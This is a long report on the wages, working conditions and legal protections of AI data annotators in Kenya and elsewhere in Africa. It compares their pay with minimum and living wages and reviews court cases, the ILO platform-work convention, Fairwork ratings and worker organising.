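The legal minimums below come from the Kenya Gazette's *The Regulation of Wages (General) (Amendment) Order, 2026* (2026), in force since 1 May. The living wage comes from the Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Lake Naivasha, Kenya* (2025). For equal pay, the table uses the $20.30 an hour that Welo Data advertises to Americans for judging search results, work similar to simple annotation.

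| Benchmark | Amount | Her pay as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Market rate she accepts | KSh 21,850 a month | 100% |
| Minimum wage, general labourer on a monthly contract | KSh 18,047 a month | 121% |
| Minimum wage, general clerk on a monthly contract | KSh 27,797 a month | 79% |
| Minimum wage, general labourer hired by the hour | KSh 161 an hour | 69% |
| Living wage, Lake Naivasha | KSh 40,655 a month | 54% |
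| Equal pay with an American | About KSh 2,640 an hour | 4% |

The annotator earns more than the minimum wage for a labourer on a monthly contract. Kenyan law sets a much higher minimum for people hired by the hour, presumably because they aren't guaranteed a full month's work. Annotators aren't either, so the hourly rate is arguably the better comparison. She earns 31% less than that rate, or 37% less if the survey's average unpaid hours for women are included.

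The minimum wage used for comparison also depends on her occupation and where she lives. Annotation resembles a clerk's work more than a cleaner's, and a general clerk's minimum is KSh 27,797. Outside Kenya's cities and larger towns, the monthly minimum for a labourer is KSh 9,268. Her income is 21% above the labourer's minimum where she lives now, but it would be more than double the minimum if she moved to a village and kept the same clients. A platform's promise to match the local minimum wage therefore means little unless the platform specifies the occupation and area.

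The living wage is meant to support a family. The Global Living Wage Coalition estimates that a family of five around Lake Naivasha, a flower-growing area northwest of Nairobi, needs KSh 56,762 a month, and assumes that each family has 1.69 full-time workers. Each worker would therefore need to take home about KSh 33,600, and the remaining KSh 7,000 or so of the living wage presumably covers taxes and other deductions. The only other Kenyan estimate, in the Coalition's *Living Wage for Rural Kericho, Kenya*, is KSh 34,604. Nairobi is probably more expensive than either place, so her real shortfall is probably larger. A single woman sharing a room could manage on less than any of these amounts, but she would have little to spare for children or an illness.

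If a Kenyan annotator were paid the same rate as an American, she would earn about KSh 515,000 a month for the same hours, far more than most Kenyan teachers or office workers. Supporters of equal pay could reply that her labels are worth as much to the developer as an American's. Both points are true, and the disagreement is over whether a fair wage should depend on conditions where the worker lives or on the value of the work to the buyer.

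Even paying African annotators the same rates as American ones wouldn't settle every complaint. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, American data workers also describe low wages, waiting for work and unpaid training.

### The case for the work as it is

Defenders of current pay compare it with annotators' alternatives. In early 2023, a Nigerian rater at Hugo, an American outsourcing firm, showed a journalist a payslip for 127,500 naira a month, or about $1.50 an hour. This was roughly four times Nigeria's minimum wage, according to Eco-Business' *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in Global South*. The rater also called the number of tasks "unimaginably crazy" and said he often worked unpaid overtime. Hugo replied that it caps the working day at eight hours and pays for any overtime a client requests.

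He worked for an outsourcing firm, though, and the evidence for freelancers is weaker. Kenyan respondents to the WageIndicator survey earned more on average than the monthly minimum wage for a labourer, but probably less per hour than most data-entry workers. The claim that annotation is better than the alternatives is therefore believable for someone whose alternative is casual labour or no work, but much less convincing for a graduate who could get an office job.

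The strongest argument in defence of current pay is that many graduates can't get a better job. Taking annotation work away would not create one. A platform can admit a worker in Nairobi without having contacts there, and someone with a laptop can start without moving house or paying for a daily bus.

Supporters make a similar argument about women. Sarayu Natarajan, who founded the Indian think tank Aapti Institute, told the journalist that families see data work as respectable, "clean and safe", and something women can do without leaving home. The article gives the example of Anu, an Indian woman with a master's degree who had been at home with her children. She now earns about $220 a month working nine to five at an annotation company near her town.

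But Anu is an employee, and the same article contains evidence that freelancing is harder for women to enter. Less than a quarter of Indian workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were women, according to a 2021 report by the research group IT for Change. Some paid large sums for an account on the grey market. Natarajan points out that women are less likely to have a laptop or the credit to buy one. Working from home removes the commute but not these costs, which probably matter at least as much in Kenya.

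#### Scale AI's account

Scale AI defended its pay most fully in *Scale and Remotasks* (September 2023). The company said that its economists review pay every quarter, taking account of local rent, healthcare and transport costs, and that it partners with the Global Living Wage Coalition. It also said that the supply of tasks varies with demand and that most Remotasks workers are part-time or use the platform to supplement their main income.

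The company also reported an anonymous survey of more than 5,000 Remotasks workers around the world. Nearly 75% rated their overall satisfaction at four or five out of five, and over 80% rated flexibility that highly. Critics of the platforms need to account for these high figures, but the survey covered people who were still using the platform and probably missed anyone who had lost an account or given up waiting for tasks. Satisfaction also depends on a person's alternatives, so someone paid less than a living wage can still be glad to have the work.

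The partnership also does not show that Scale AI pays a living wage. The Global Living Wage Coalition, whose leading members include Fairtrade International and the Rainforest Alliance, publishes its estimates, and a company can consult them and still pay a lower amount that it considers competitive. Scale AI promised "fair and competitive compensation" but gave no rates. For Outlier, it has since cited the local minimum wage, which for a Nairobi labourer is 44% of the Coalition's living wage estimate for Lake Naivasha.

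SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, cites 2025 reporting in which Filipino workers for Scale AI said they earned less than the legal minimum. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Scale AI creating race to the bottom* summarises earlier reports that Remotasks workers in the Philippines tried to trace missing payments and in some cases lost their accounts. Flamman reports that Boris, the student in Cameroon, made about 21 cents an hour on Remotasks. Even as a rough estimate, that is hard to reconcile with a pay policy based on local rent, healthcare and transport, unless the company counts only the time he spends drawing boxes.

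### The case against

Critics argue that consent means little when thousands of people are competing for the same task. In April 2016, Graham and colleagues counted 21,700 searchable Kenyan profiles on one large marketplace, but only 1,500 had ever billed an hour or earned a dollar. In Nigeria, only 200 of 7,000 had. These counts leave out successful freelancers who had hidden their profiles because they had enough work, and include people who never seriously looked for any. Even so, a client who disliked one Kenyan's price could choose from thousands of others.

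Antonio Casilli and his co-authors also link low annotation pay in poorer countries to an oversupply of workers. Labour hedging adds to the oversupply and makes workers bear the cost when a client delays a project.

Joan Kinyua reports in *Human Capital* (2026) that some people work for a full month without being paid and have nobody to report it to, while others work 18 hours a day and still have no medical cover for their children. One man she spoke to moved to a better neighbourhood whenever he had a contract, so that his children could grow up there, and back to a slum when it ended.

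She thinks companies come to Kenya for "cheap, quality labor" because so many educated, English-speaking Kenyans are out of work. Defenders of the work say the same unemployment is why Kenyans need it. The two sides disagree about who should benefit. Kinyua compares the workforce to a cake that Kenya's president should sell at the highest price but is giving away to please American technology executives.

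Her argument is weaker where it relies on the size of the industry. She thinks AI is now the biggest employer of young Kenyans, but this seems very unlikely, since annotators must be a small part of even Kenya's gig economy. If annotation is a small share of youth employment, Kenya has less to bargain with than she suggests, because a developer could find the same number of workers elsewhere.

Foreigners plausibly capture most of the value, but their share is hard to measure. Most of the firms that Pidoux and colleagues mapped have their headquarters outside Africa, which suggests where the profits go but not how large they are. Olatunji Osho-Williams concludes in *AI's Dark Secrets* (The Cairo Review, October 2026) that while the Global North benefits from the AI boom, multinational companies should protect data workers and be accountable for their wellbeing.

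One case from Graham and colleagues' study shows how large an intermediary's share can be. Maya, a Malaysian student, offered to do a writing job for $25. The client chose a freelancer with better ratings who had asked for $75, and this freelancer then offered Maya all the writing for $7.50, a tenth of the price. The intermediary was another freelancer, who could have been in any country, so the problem isn't only one of rich countries and poor ones.

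Much of the case against current pay concerns problems that higher hourly rates alone would not fix. Asked what she would change, Kinyua listed normal hours, holidays, hospital bills, an end to arbitrary account closures and knowing who she was working for, as well as pay.

### Benefits and harms in the same workers

The study by Graham and colleagues is old and covers all kinds of online gig work, but it remains useful because the researchers asked the same people about both the benefits and drawbacks of the work. Over three years they interviewed 125 workers (80 in sub-Saharan Africa and 45 in Southeast Asia) and 27 others, such as policymakers and platform managers. They also surveyed 456 workers in the two regions and analysed transactions from a major platform.

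In the survey, 68% said the income was important or very important to their household, and 53% strongly agreed that their job involved solving complex tasks. But 43% felt easily replaceable, 55% said they worked at very high speed, and 22% had pain from the work. Since 68% and 43% add up to 111%, at least 11% of respondents both considered the income important and felt easily replaceable. By the same reasoning, at least 23% considered it important and worked at very high speed. The true overlaps could be much larger.

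Sharon, a Kenyan, had a local job during the day, worked online for five or six hours each evening and worked at weekends too, for a total of about 70 hours a week. The online work gave her a second income on top of her local job, as its defenders promise, but it took up most of her free time.

The sample doesn't represent all online workers. The researchers could invite only people with searchable profiles, and those uninterested in answering questions would have ignored the invitation. The study can show that benefits and harms occur together, but not how common either is among annotators today.

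The researchers also found that clients tended to assume workers from poorer countries would do less valuable work, unless testimonials or a long record showed otherwise. They found no sign of widespread prejudice against workers with good records. Moses, a translator from a Nairobi slum, avoided the problem by telling clients he was in Australia. If clients underpay Kenyans partly because they misjudge them, better information would narrow the pay gap without an equal-pay rule, but it wouldn't change the part of the gap that exists because Kenyans have fewer alternatives.

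### Pay and accuracy

Developers would have a selfish reason to pay more if better pay produced better data. Laux and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 307 people recruited through the research platform Prolific, all living in Europe or North America. Each person looked at 100 photographs of building entrances and decided, for each one, whether a person in a wheelchair could get in.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three sets of instructions. The first group got clear rules, for example that a doorstep could be no higher than two centimetres and a ramp needed a handrail. The second got an incomplete version of these rules. The third got only a general standard, that wheelchair users must be able to enter without help. Half the participants could also win a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

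People given clear rules labelled 85.6% of images correctly, compared with 76.8% for people given incomplete rules and 74.9% for those given the general standard. The bonus had a smaller effect, raising accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, and this effect was statistically significant only among people with clear rules. With both clear rules and the bonus, accuracy reached 86.7%.

Clear rules did better partly because the researchers had used the same rules to decide which answers were correct. Developers are in a similar position, though, because they define what they want from a label, and they only have to write that definition down once, however many images they have. Participants with clear rules took 15% longer per image than those with the general standard, so a worker paid a fixed price per image would earn less per hour under clear rules unless the developer raised the price.

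For a developer who needs high accuracy, a bonus may be as good a purchase as more workers. At 80% accuracy, a participant would win the bonus about two times in three, so it cost roughly £2 per person and produced about two more correct labels out of 100. Each extra correct label therefore cost about £1, compared with about 6 pence for an ordinary one. The usual alternative is to hire two more people to label each image and take the majority's answer. That could raise accuracy from 78% to about 88% for £9, which is also close to £1 for each extra correct label, but it won't work as well if people all misread the same instructions.

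Laux and colleagues use the result to argue for fairer wages, but they tested a one-off bonus for accuracy. A higher wage might keep experienced annotators on a project or attract better ones, but the labelling took under five minutes, which was too short to measure either effect. The experiment also included no one whose pay was too low to live on. A Kenyan earning 86 cents an hour might respond to a raise very differently from a European earning a few pounds in a spare moment. The experiment gives buyers a good reason to write clearer instructions and a modest reason to reward accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a living wage would pay for itself.

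### The risk of losing the work

Platforms and their defenders can answer any demand for higher pay by saying that the work would go elsewhere. Kenyans had the same argument about employees in 2026, when the union federation COTU backed the 12% increase in the minimum wage and businesses prepared for higher labour costs (Lawi, 2026, *COTU backs new wage rise as businesses brace for higher labour costs*). That increase may even have backfired for annotators, because it made employees more expensive but not freelancers, which gives companies another reason to use platforms.

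The seriousness of the threat depends on the benchmark. Raising the Nairobi annotator's pay to the Lake Naivasha living wage would cost 74 cents more per paid hour, or about $3,700 on a 5,000-hour project, and few developers would abandon a useful dataset over that amount. Paying her the American rate would add about $97,000 and remove any financial reason to hire in Kenya.

Annotation companies move to save money. Muzammil Hussain, who founded the Indian firm Tika Data, told Eco-Business that he set up in small towns and villages because clients don't pay much for simple work. Image labelling can be done almost anywhere, but most people able to transcribe Swahili live in East Africa, so they could probably ask for more without losing the work to another continent. Sama's experience suggests that a company can improve pay and stay in business. According to Fairwork (2023), Sama guaranteed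 its workers a living wage and ended unpaid overtime, and it continued working for Meta. Meta later ended the contract, but no available evidence links that decision to wages.

Software is a greater threat, and low pay offers little protection from it. The AI model in the OSWorld-Pro project cost $250, and human labellers would have had to work for less than five cents an hour to match that. If a model is good enough, Kenyan annotators will lose the work whether they earn 86 cents an hour or $1.60. Developers who still need people are paying for reliability, and another 74 cents an hour is unlikely to stop them from hiring annotators.

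## Law, voluntary standards and workers' organisations

Labour law in sub-Saharan Africa mainly protects employees, and annotation platforms treat their workers as self-employed. A platform that pays a Kenyan freelancer less than the minimum wage therefore usually breaks no law. In June 2026 the ILO adopted the first treaty on platform work. It also covers self-employed people, but gives them fewer rights than it gives employees. The treaty isn't in force yet, so freelancers still depend on national law, on platforms' own promises and on what they can win by organising.

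### Employment status in Kenya

Kenya's Employment Act covers people who work for an employer under a contract *of service*, but not people who are in business for themselves and work under a contract *for services*. *AI and the African Gig Economy*, a November 2025 study by CIPIT, a law and technology centre in Nairobi, explains what annotators lose when they count as self-employed.

An employee gets at least 21 working days of paid leave a year, a weekly rest day, 90 days of maternity leave and paid sick leave. Work beyond 52 hours a week counts as overtime and earns at least one and a half times the normal rate. Before dismissing someone for misconduct or poor work, an employer must give notice, explain the accusation and listen to the answer. The notice period typically ranges from seven days on contracts shorter than three months to a month on longer ones.

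When Kenyans lost their Remotasks accounts in March 2024, the company blamed poor work, multiple accounts and false information, and gave workers no way to appeal, according to CIPIT. If they had been employees, Remotasks would have had to give them notice or pay in place of it, and to hear each person's response to the accusations.

Kenya's laws on work injuries and trade unions use much the same definition of an employee. A freelance annotator who becomes ill after months of labelling violent videos therefore can't claim the compensation for occupational disease that an employee could.

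Workers can ask a court to recognise them as employees whatever their contract calls them, but according to CIPIT, Kenyan courts have yet to do so for gig workers. Someone who worked full time on one project, with the platform setting the price and timing the work, would probably have the best chance. Most annotators also use their own laptops, choose when to log in and can work for competing platforms, which weakens their case. A freelancer on Upwork would have an even weaker case, because she sets her own price and may have a dozen clients.

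#### Data protection

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 may be more useful to freelancers, because it protects anyone whose personal data a company handles, whatever their employment status. It also applies to companies abroad that handle the data of people in Kenya. An annotator can ask a platform for the data it holds on her, including reviews of her work, and ask it to correct mistakes. The Data Protection Commissioner can investigate complaints and fine companies, and workers can seek compensation.

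Section 35 of the Act lets a company rely on an automated decision with serious effects, such as closing an account, if it needs the decision to carry out a contract. The company must notify the person, who can then ask it to reconsider. CIPIT reads the section too strictly, as requiring the person's consent and some human involvement before software makes such a decision.

CIPIT's analysis of the Act suggests that data protection law does address transparency about platforms' algorithms, although CIPIT says early in the study that it does not. The Act's rights to see one's data and contest automated decisions give a freelancer at least a formal way to ask why she lost her account. It is less clear whether a platform would have to change a quality score that it calculated correctly but the worker considers unfair.

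New legislation may not fill the gaps. An opinion article in The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, criticises the country's 2026 AI Bill for relying largely on traditional ideas of employment, although millions of young Kenyans work in informal or platform jobs.

### Nigeria, South Africa and Ghana

According to CIPIT, Nigeria's Labour Act generally covers only manual and clerical workers. An annotator who draws boxes around cars in images might count as a clerical worker, but a doctor who corrects a chatbot's medical answers probably wouldn't, even with an employment contract. Nigerian courts decide whether someone is an employee by looking at who supplies the tools, how the person is paid, who sets the hours and where the work happens. They take this test from *Shena Security v Afropak*, a 2008 case in which the Supreme Court found an employment relationship even though there was no written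 contract.

Most of these factors count against a freelance annotator, who works at home on her own computer. She could argue that the platform controls her through its prices, instructions and scores, but she would need evidence, and the platform holds most of it. The National Industrial Court in Lagos refused to declare two drivers employees of Uber, partly because they hadn't proved an employment relationship. It also found that they had used a procedure unsuited to disputed facts. The ruling left the employment status of Nigerian platform drivers, and therefore of annotators, uncertain.

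South African law is more favourable to workers with low earnings. The country's Labour Relations Act presumes that a person earning below a set threshold is an employee if any one of seven conditions applies, unless the company proves otherwise. One condition is economic dependence on the company. Another is having worked for it for an average of at least 40 hours a month over the past three months. A South African with steady work from one platform could meet the hours condition, but someone who spends most of the month waiting for tasks might not.

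An annotator would also have to sue the right company. In 2017 South Africa's labour arbitration body ruled that Uber drivers were employees, but the Labour Court set the ruling aside the following year. The drivers had brought their case against Uber's South African subsidiary, while their contracts were with a Dutch company. If an annotator's contract is with an American company, there may be no local subsidiary for her to sue.

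Ghana's Labour Act of 2003 defines a worker as someone employed under a contract of employment. This definition covers casual, temporary and part-time employees, so irregular hours alone wouldn't exclude an annotator, but self-employment would.

CIPIT compares African law with the European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers employment status and automated management. The directive applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. Under the directive, a platform could therefore owe a worker in Lisbon an explanation for closing their account but owe a worker in Nairobi nothing.

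### Suing the company behind the work

Former Facebook moderators at the outsourcing firms Sama and Majorel sued over their dismissal, bringing claims against both firms and their foreign client, Meta, which owns Facebook. According to CIPIT, Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court ruled in 2023 that the case against Meta could go ahead in Kenya.

CIPIT gives two conflicting accounts of what the Court of Appeal then decided in 2024. According to one passage, the court held that gig workers are not employees. According to another, it confirmed that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction over Meta and let the workers' claims proceed. The second account is more believable, because the appeal concerned jurisdiction and the moderators had employment contracts with outsourcing firms.

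Jurisdiction only allows a court to hear the case, and the moderators still have to show that Meta is legally responsible for how its contractors treated them. The lawyer Mercy Mutemi told the Kenyan newspaper Nation that if they succeed, technology companies could become liable for wrongdoing inside the firms they hire. Opponents fear that foreign companies would then take their business elsewhere.

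A freelancer usually has a contract with the platform itself, so she doesn't have to prove that one company is responsible for another's conduct. But the contract may require her to use a court or arbitrator abroad. To sue the AI developer that ordered the work, she first has to identify it, and non-disclosure agreements and long chains of intermediaries make that difficult.

#### Kenya's business laws bill

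Parliament could weaken the moderators' legal gains. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024 mainly concerns banking, microfinance and industrial regulation, but gig workers object to clauses 10, 11 and 12. The Kenya Union of Gig Workers opposes the bill as an attempt to stop workers from suing technology companies, according to The Standard's *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights*. The bill's sponsor, Senator Aaron Cheruiyot, replies that Kenyan labour law would still apply to employment disputes and that Kenya needs the changes to compete for outsourcing work.

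Cheruiyot's reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because labour law could still apply to a Kenyan outsourcing firm while its foreign client escaped liability. Workers would then keep their rights against the smaller outsourcing firm but lose their claim against the client, which has more money and more influence over the contract.

The Senate passed the business laws bill, and 36 petitioners, including digital workers and civil society groups, asked the High Court to stop it. Lawi (2026), in *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill*, reports that the judge dismissed the case in June as premature because the National Assembly could still amend or reject the bill. The judge left open a later challenge if the legislature violated the petitioners' right to take part.

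Kipruto (2026) reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that the bill was at its second reading in July, with debate due to resume on the 28th. Wycliffe Alutalala, who chairs the Africa Tech Workers Movement, wanted clause 10 to classify people hired online as employees. That change would matter much more to freelance annotators than the dispute over outsourcing clients, because it would give them the protections of the Employment Act.

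### Convention No. 193

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention No. 193, is the first binding international agreement devoted to platform work. The International Labour Conference adopted it in Geneva on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Delegates vote individually, and each member state can send two from government, one from employers and one from workers.

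The governments of South Africa (Le Poidevin, Reuters), Namibia (Human Rights Watch, 2026) and Togo (allAfrica, *Togo*, 2026) voted in favour. Libya, in North Africa, abstained. None of these sources lists the votes of Kenya, Nigeria or Ghana.

The United States, where Scale AI and many of its competitors are based, voted against the Convention. Its representative, Lorenzo Riboni, argued that overly rigid rules hinder innovation and harm the workers they are meant to help. During the negotiations, employers' representatives and a few governments also wanted looser rules, while workers' representatives and most governments wanted stronger ones.

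#### Who it covers

Article 1 of the Convention defines a platform as a company, or in some cases a person, that uses automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work, whether online or in a particular location. Human Rights Watch names data labelling as an example of the online work covered. Article 2 extends the Convention to workers in the informal economy.

De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that this definition includes sites that shape matching, payments, ratings or rankings, but not simple job boards. On this reading, the Convention covers both Upwork and annotation platforms such as Outlier. It may not cover informal networks that pass work to Kenyans through personal contacts, because software may play no part in deciding who gets the job.

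Article 1 also defines intermediaries, which stand between a platform and a worker. A subcontractor that recruits annotators for an American platform would be one. Someone who rents out an Outlier account might also fit the definition where national law includes individuals, though a worker who complained about that person would have to reveal that she had broken the platform's rules. Under Article 24, governments that permit intermediaries must decide which duties belong to the intermediary and which to the platform.

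The Convention places its duties on states, which must regulate platforms and intermediaries. It creates no separate duty for the AI developers that order the data to ensure decent pay, so a developer could follow the rules simply by buying from a platform that follows them.

After consulting employers and workers, a government can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers that pose "special problems of a substantial nature", but it must give the ILO its reasons. A government that has trouble regulating foreign websites might be tempted to exclude online work, although all online work would be hard to describe as a limited category.

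#### Employment status and pay

Article 9 requires governments to ensure that platforms classify workers correctly, mainly on the basis of how the work and the pay are organised. It doesn't say that platform workers are employees. De Stefano interprets it to mean that a contract can't make someone a contractor if the facts indicate that she is an employee, for instance if she can't negotiate prices, choose her working methods or build up her own clients. An ILO recommendation from 2006 already contained this principle, but recommendations aren't binding.

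Most annotators on platforms can't negotiate prices, which supports their claim to be employees, but they can usually refuse work, which weakens it. Article 9 would require governments to take such facts into account but doesn't rank them, so two countries could ratify the Convention and still disagree about whether the same Outlier worker is an employee.

Whether a worker counts as an employee affects pay more than anything else in the Convention. Under Article 10, only workers in an employment relationship must receive at least the minimum wage and compensation for expenses in line with national law. Governments need only consider providing similar protection for the self-employed. If a Kenyan court ruled that the average woman in WageIndicator's survey was an employee entitled to a labourer's hourly minimum wage, her platform would have to raise her pay by 44%, from about KSh 112 an hour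 to KSh 161.

Self-employed workers have a right to receive the money they are owed in full and on time, but what they are owed depends on national law and their contract. If the contract makes payment conditional on a reviewer accepting the work, a platform might owe nothing for a rejected task. The Convention also doesn't limit working hours or require pay for time spent waiting, even though unpaid time is probably the main reason many annotators earn less than the advertised rate. Article 11 does require platforms to give workers clear information about their pay and any deductions.

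| Article | Right | Employees | Self-employed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Freedom to organise and bargain collectively | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Leaving work that seriously endangers life or health | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Full and timely payment of money owed | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Minimum wage | Yes, where one applies | Governments must only consider it |
| 12 | Access to social security | At least equal to other employees | At least equal to other self-employed people |
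| 13 | Information about automated management | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | Explanation and review of automated decisions | Yes | Yes, but governments may take status into account |
| 17 | Protection from unlawful deactivation | Yes | Yes |

The right to leave dangerous work could help people who label disturbing material. De Stefano gives the example of an online worker who should be able to stop looking at harmful content without a penalty. But Article 5 applies only when the worker reasonably believes the danger is "imminent and serious". Someone having a panic attack may meet that condition more easily than someone whose insomnia develops over several months.

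Equal access to social security helps little where self-employed people have almost no coverage. Alutalala, who has worked for Uber for 11 years, said in a Spice FM interview reported by Kipruto that the company doesn't pay his health or pension contributions. If Kenya treats other contractors the same way, Article 12 alone wouldn't change his situation.

#### Automated decisions and deactivation

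Before taking someone on, a platform must tell them if it uses automated systems to monitor or evaluate work or to make decisions about it. Article 13 also entitles workers' organisations to this information. Mindrift or Outlier would have to tell an applicant how far software affects her access to tasks, though not necessarily the formula behind her score.

Under Article 15, a worker can request a written explanation when software has made a significant decision that harms her working arrangements and access to work. She can also ask for a review if the decision stops a payment or closes her account. Governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement" in both the explanation and the review.

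If Nigeria had ratified the Convention and put it into law, Blessing, the Nigerian whose Mindrift account was closed with about $140 in it, could have demanded to know which rule she had broken, provided that software made the decision. If a Mindrift employee closed her account, Article 15 wouldn't apply, although she would still have a right to the money she was owed and to a fair way of resolving the dispute. A worker may not know whether software or a person closed the account, and a platform could say that a member of staff had approved the closure.

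De Stefano thinks a review must involve a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision, because software that repeats its own calculation isn't really reviewing the decision. This is a sensible reading of the article, but the wording also allows a weaker one, under which a government might accept a person who spends a few seconds confirming each decision. De Stefano discloses that he assisted the workers' side during the negotiations and drafted a proposed convention at the request of the International Trade Union Confederation, so employers may read the compromise differently.

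Article 17 prohibits deactivation on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, but it doesn't require a platform to have a good reason. A platform could probably close accounts because a project has ended, but it couldn't remove workers for joining a union. De Stefano argues that "unlawful" can also include arbitrary closures that breach a duty of good faith, and that "suspension" can include quietly cutting off someone's access to tasks. Courts would have to decide whether to accept these interpretations.

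The official record will give them less guidance than usual on what Articles 14, 15 and 17 and some related provisions were supposed to mean, because the Employer and Worker spokespersons negotiated these in private. In *ILC114* (2026), a statement to the conference, the European Union supported the Convention but deeply regretted the way the parties had reached it.

The ILO had also planned to adopt a recommendation with more detailed, non-binding advice on implementation, but the negotiators ran out of time to finish it. It could have clarified what a useful explanation contains or how a small country should deal with a platform that has no office there. For now, each government has to work out these questions for itself.

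#### Ratification

The Convention binds only states that ratify it. It comes into force 12 months after the ILO registers the second ratification, and any state that ratifies later is bound 12 months after its own ratification. No country appears to have ratified it by early December 2026, so it could come into force in December 2027 at the earliest.

Trade unions are pressing African governments to ratify the Convention. On the day of the vote, ITUC-Africa (2026), the continent's main trade union federation, urged them to do so without delay and to involve platform workers in writing national laws. In Mauritius, union leaders met the labour minister on 7 September to ask for ratification, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. Ratification by Kenya would probably matter most to annotators because so many of those who have spoken publicly live there, but its government is trying to attract the foreign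 companies that the Convention would regulate.

### A closed account in Nairobi

Suppose a self-employed annotator in Nairobi works for a platform in California. Its software closes her account while the platform still owes her $140 for approved work. She wants an explanation, the money and her account back.

At present, Kenya's Data Protection Act gives an annotator there her best chance of getting a platform to explain a decision about her. She can ask the platform for her personal data and for a new decision, and complain to the Data Protection Commissioner if it refuses. The Commissioner could order the platform to comply or fine it, but would have trouble collecting the fine from a company with no office or bank account in Kenya.

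Contract law governs the $140. Kenya's Small Claims Court handles contract disputes of this size, but the platform's terms may specify California law and a Californian court or arbitrator. Hiring an American lawyer would cost far more than she could recover. She can't rely on the Employment Act's rules on notice and hearings unless she persuades a Kenyan court that she is an employee.

If Kenya ratified the Convention, its constitution would make the Convention part of Kenyan law. An annotator might then be able to cite it in court, but most of its articles require the government to take measures and place no direct duties on companies. So in practice, Kenya would need a law requiring platforms to explain automated decisions, review account closures and pay what they owe. Article 24 would oblige Kenya to apply these rules to people working in the country, even if their clients were abroad.

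Kenya could also prevent the platform from forcing her to sue in California. Article 19 provides that the law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" govern a worker's terms, but it allows exceptions and takes the contract into account. De Stefano argues that it must be read with Article 21, which provides for easy access to effective remedies for workers. A clause that made her sue in California to recover $140 would be hard to reconcile with Article 21. National legislation banning such clauses would protect her more reliably than his interpretation, which no court has yet tested.

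Even if a Kenyan court ruled in an annotator's favour, Kenya would still have to enforce the judgment. It would have most influence over a platform that has a Kenyan subsidiary or depends on Kenyan workers for a language it can't easily find elsewhere. A Californian court can recognise a foreign judgment for money, though generally not a foreign fine, so the annotator might eventually recover her pay there, but she would need a lawyer in California. The platform could also leave Kenya in response to new rules, as Remotasks did in 2024 for other reasons.

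The United States would have no duty to help her under the Convention unless it ratified the treaty. Le Poidevin notes that the country has often declined to ratify ILO conventions, and its vote against this one makes ratification unlikely. Without ratification, California's courts could hear an ordinary claim for breach of contract, but not a claim that the platform had violated the Convention.

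A suspended annotator would find her account the hardest thing to recover. She might get it back if a review found a mistake, but the Convention does not guarantee her another task. If the platform reopened the account but sent her no work, she would have to show that this amounted to another suspension, when the real reason might be that the platform's client had stopped ordering data.

### Fairwork's ratings

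Voluntary ratings can cover platforms that national law doesn't. Fairwork, the research project that measured microworkers' pay in 2023, gives platforms a total score out of ten for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. In each category, a platform earns one point for meeting a basic standard and a second for meeting a more demanding one. Of the 16 online work platforms Fairwork rated in 2025, only four could show that their workers earned at least the local minimum wage.

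Fairwork gives a point only when it has enough evidence that a platform meets the standard. A platform can miss the point for pay because its workers earn too little, because it doesn't know how many unpaid hours they work, or because it won't share its records. The other 12 platforms therefore didn't necessarily pay everyone less than the minimum. But a company that has promised to meet the local minimum wage should be able to show that it does, and it can't know whether it does unless it records unpaid time.

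A rating of an outsourcing firm is easier to interpret than a rating of a platform. Sama knows its employees' wages and scheduled hours, so Fairwork could check in 2023 whether the firm had introduced a living wage and ended unpaid overtime. An annotation platform may know how long an annotator spent on each task but not how long she waited for it. The platform could also earn a higher score by improving its contract or appeals process, without sending her any more work.

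Fairwork can publish a low score but can't fine a platform or order it to reopen an account. Its influence depends on companies caring about their reputation with clients and workers. Workers in Nairobi with few other options will probably apply to a low-scoring platform anyway. Clients have more power, because they can write standards into their contracts. Anthropic, for example, requires its subcontractors to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. If a developer made a minimum Fairwork score a condition of buying data, platforms competing for its business would have a much stronger reason to raise their scores.

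### The Data Labelers Association

Kenyan data workers founded the Data Labelers Association in early 2025 to campaign for fair pay, mental health support and labour rights. Its leaders, Kinyua, Kanyugi and Asia, have all worked as data labellers. By June 2026 it had 1,100 members. The association represents both freelancers and employees of outsourcing firms, whose interests overlap on pay and mental health but differ on issues such as account closures.

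The association has also worked on a model contract and a voluntary code of conduct for AI data work. CIPIT traces both to the association's meetings with other organisations and a policy competition in 2025. It describes them as initiatives under development and names no company that has signed the code. Workers cannot rely on the code unless companies adopt it. The model contract could be useful sooner, because a small client on Upwork might accept it from a freelancer, but a large platform would insist on its own terms.

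In June 2026 the association joined other African labour groups in calling for a binding ILO convention (HapaKenya, *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit*, 2026). According to The Standard (2026), the Kenyan groups included the Africa Content Moderators Union and an association of women drivers. Annotators are a small group that few politicians have heard of, and the alliance let them campaign alongside drivers, who are far more visible.

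One of their allies, the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, dates from 2024 and wants the law to recognise gig workers as employees. It also wants platforms to explain how they share out work, evaluate people and suspend accounts. Employee status would bring annotators a minimum wage, paid leave and protection from unfair dismissal, but fewer people might get work. If a small language pool had 500 hours of tasks a month, 200 freelancers could do 2.5 hours each, but there would be too little work for three full-time employees.

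Part-time employment could spread the work more widely, and those three people would have real jobs. But students and parents who want a few flexible hours might lose them. Someone who depends entirely on annotation has more to gain from employee status than someone who does it for extra income, so it is difficult for one organisation to represent both.

### Why freelancers find it hard to organise

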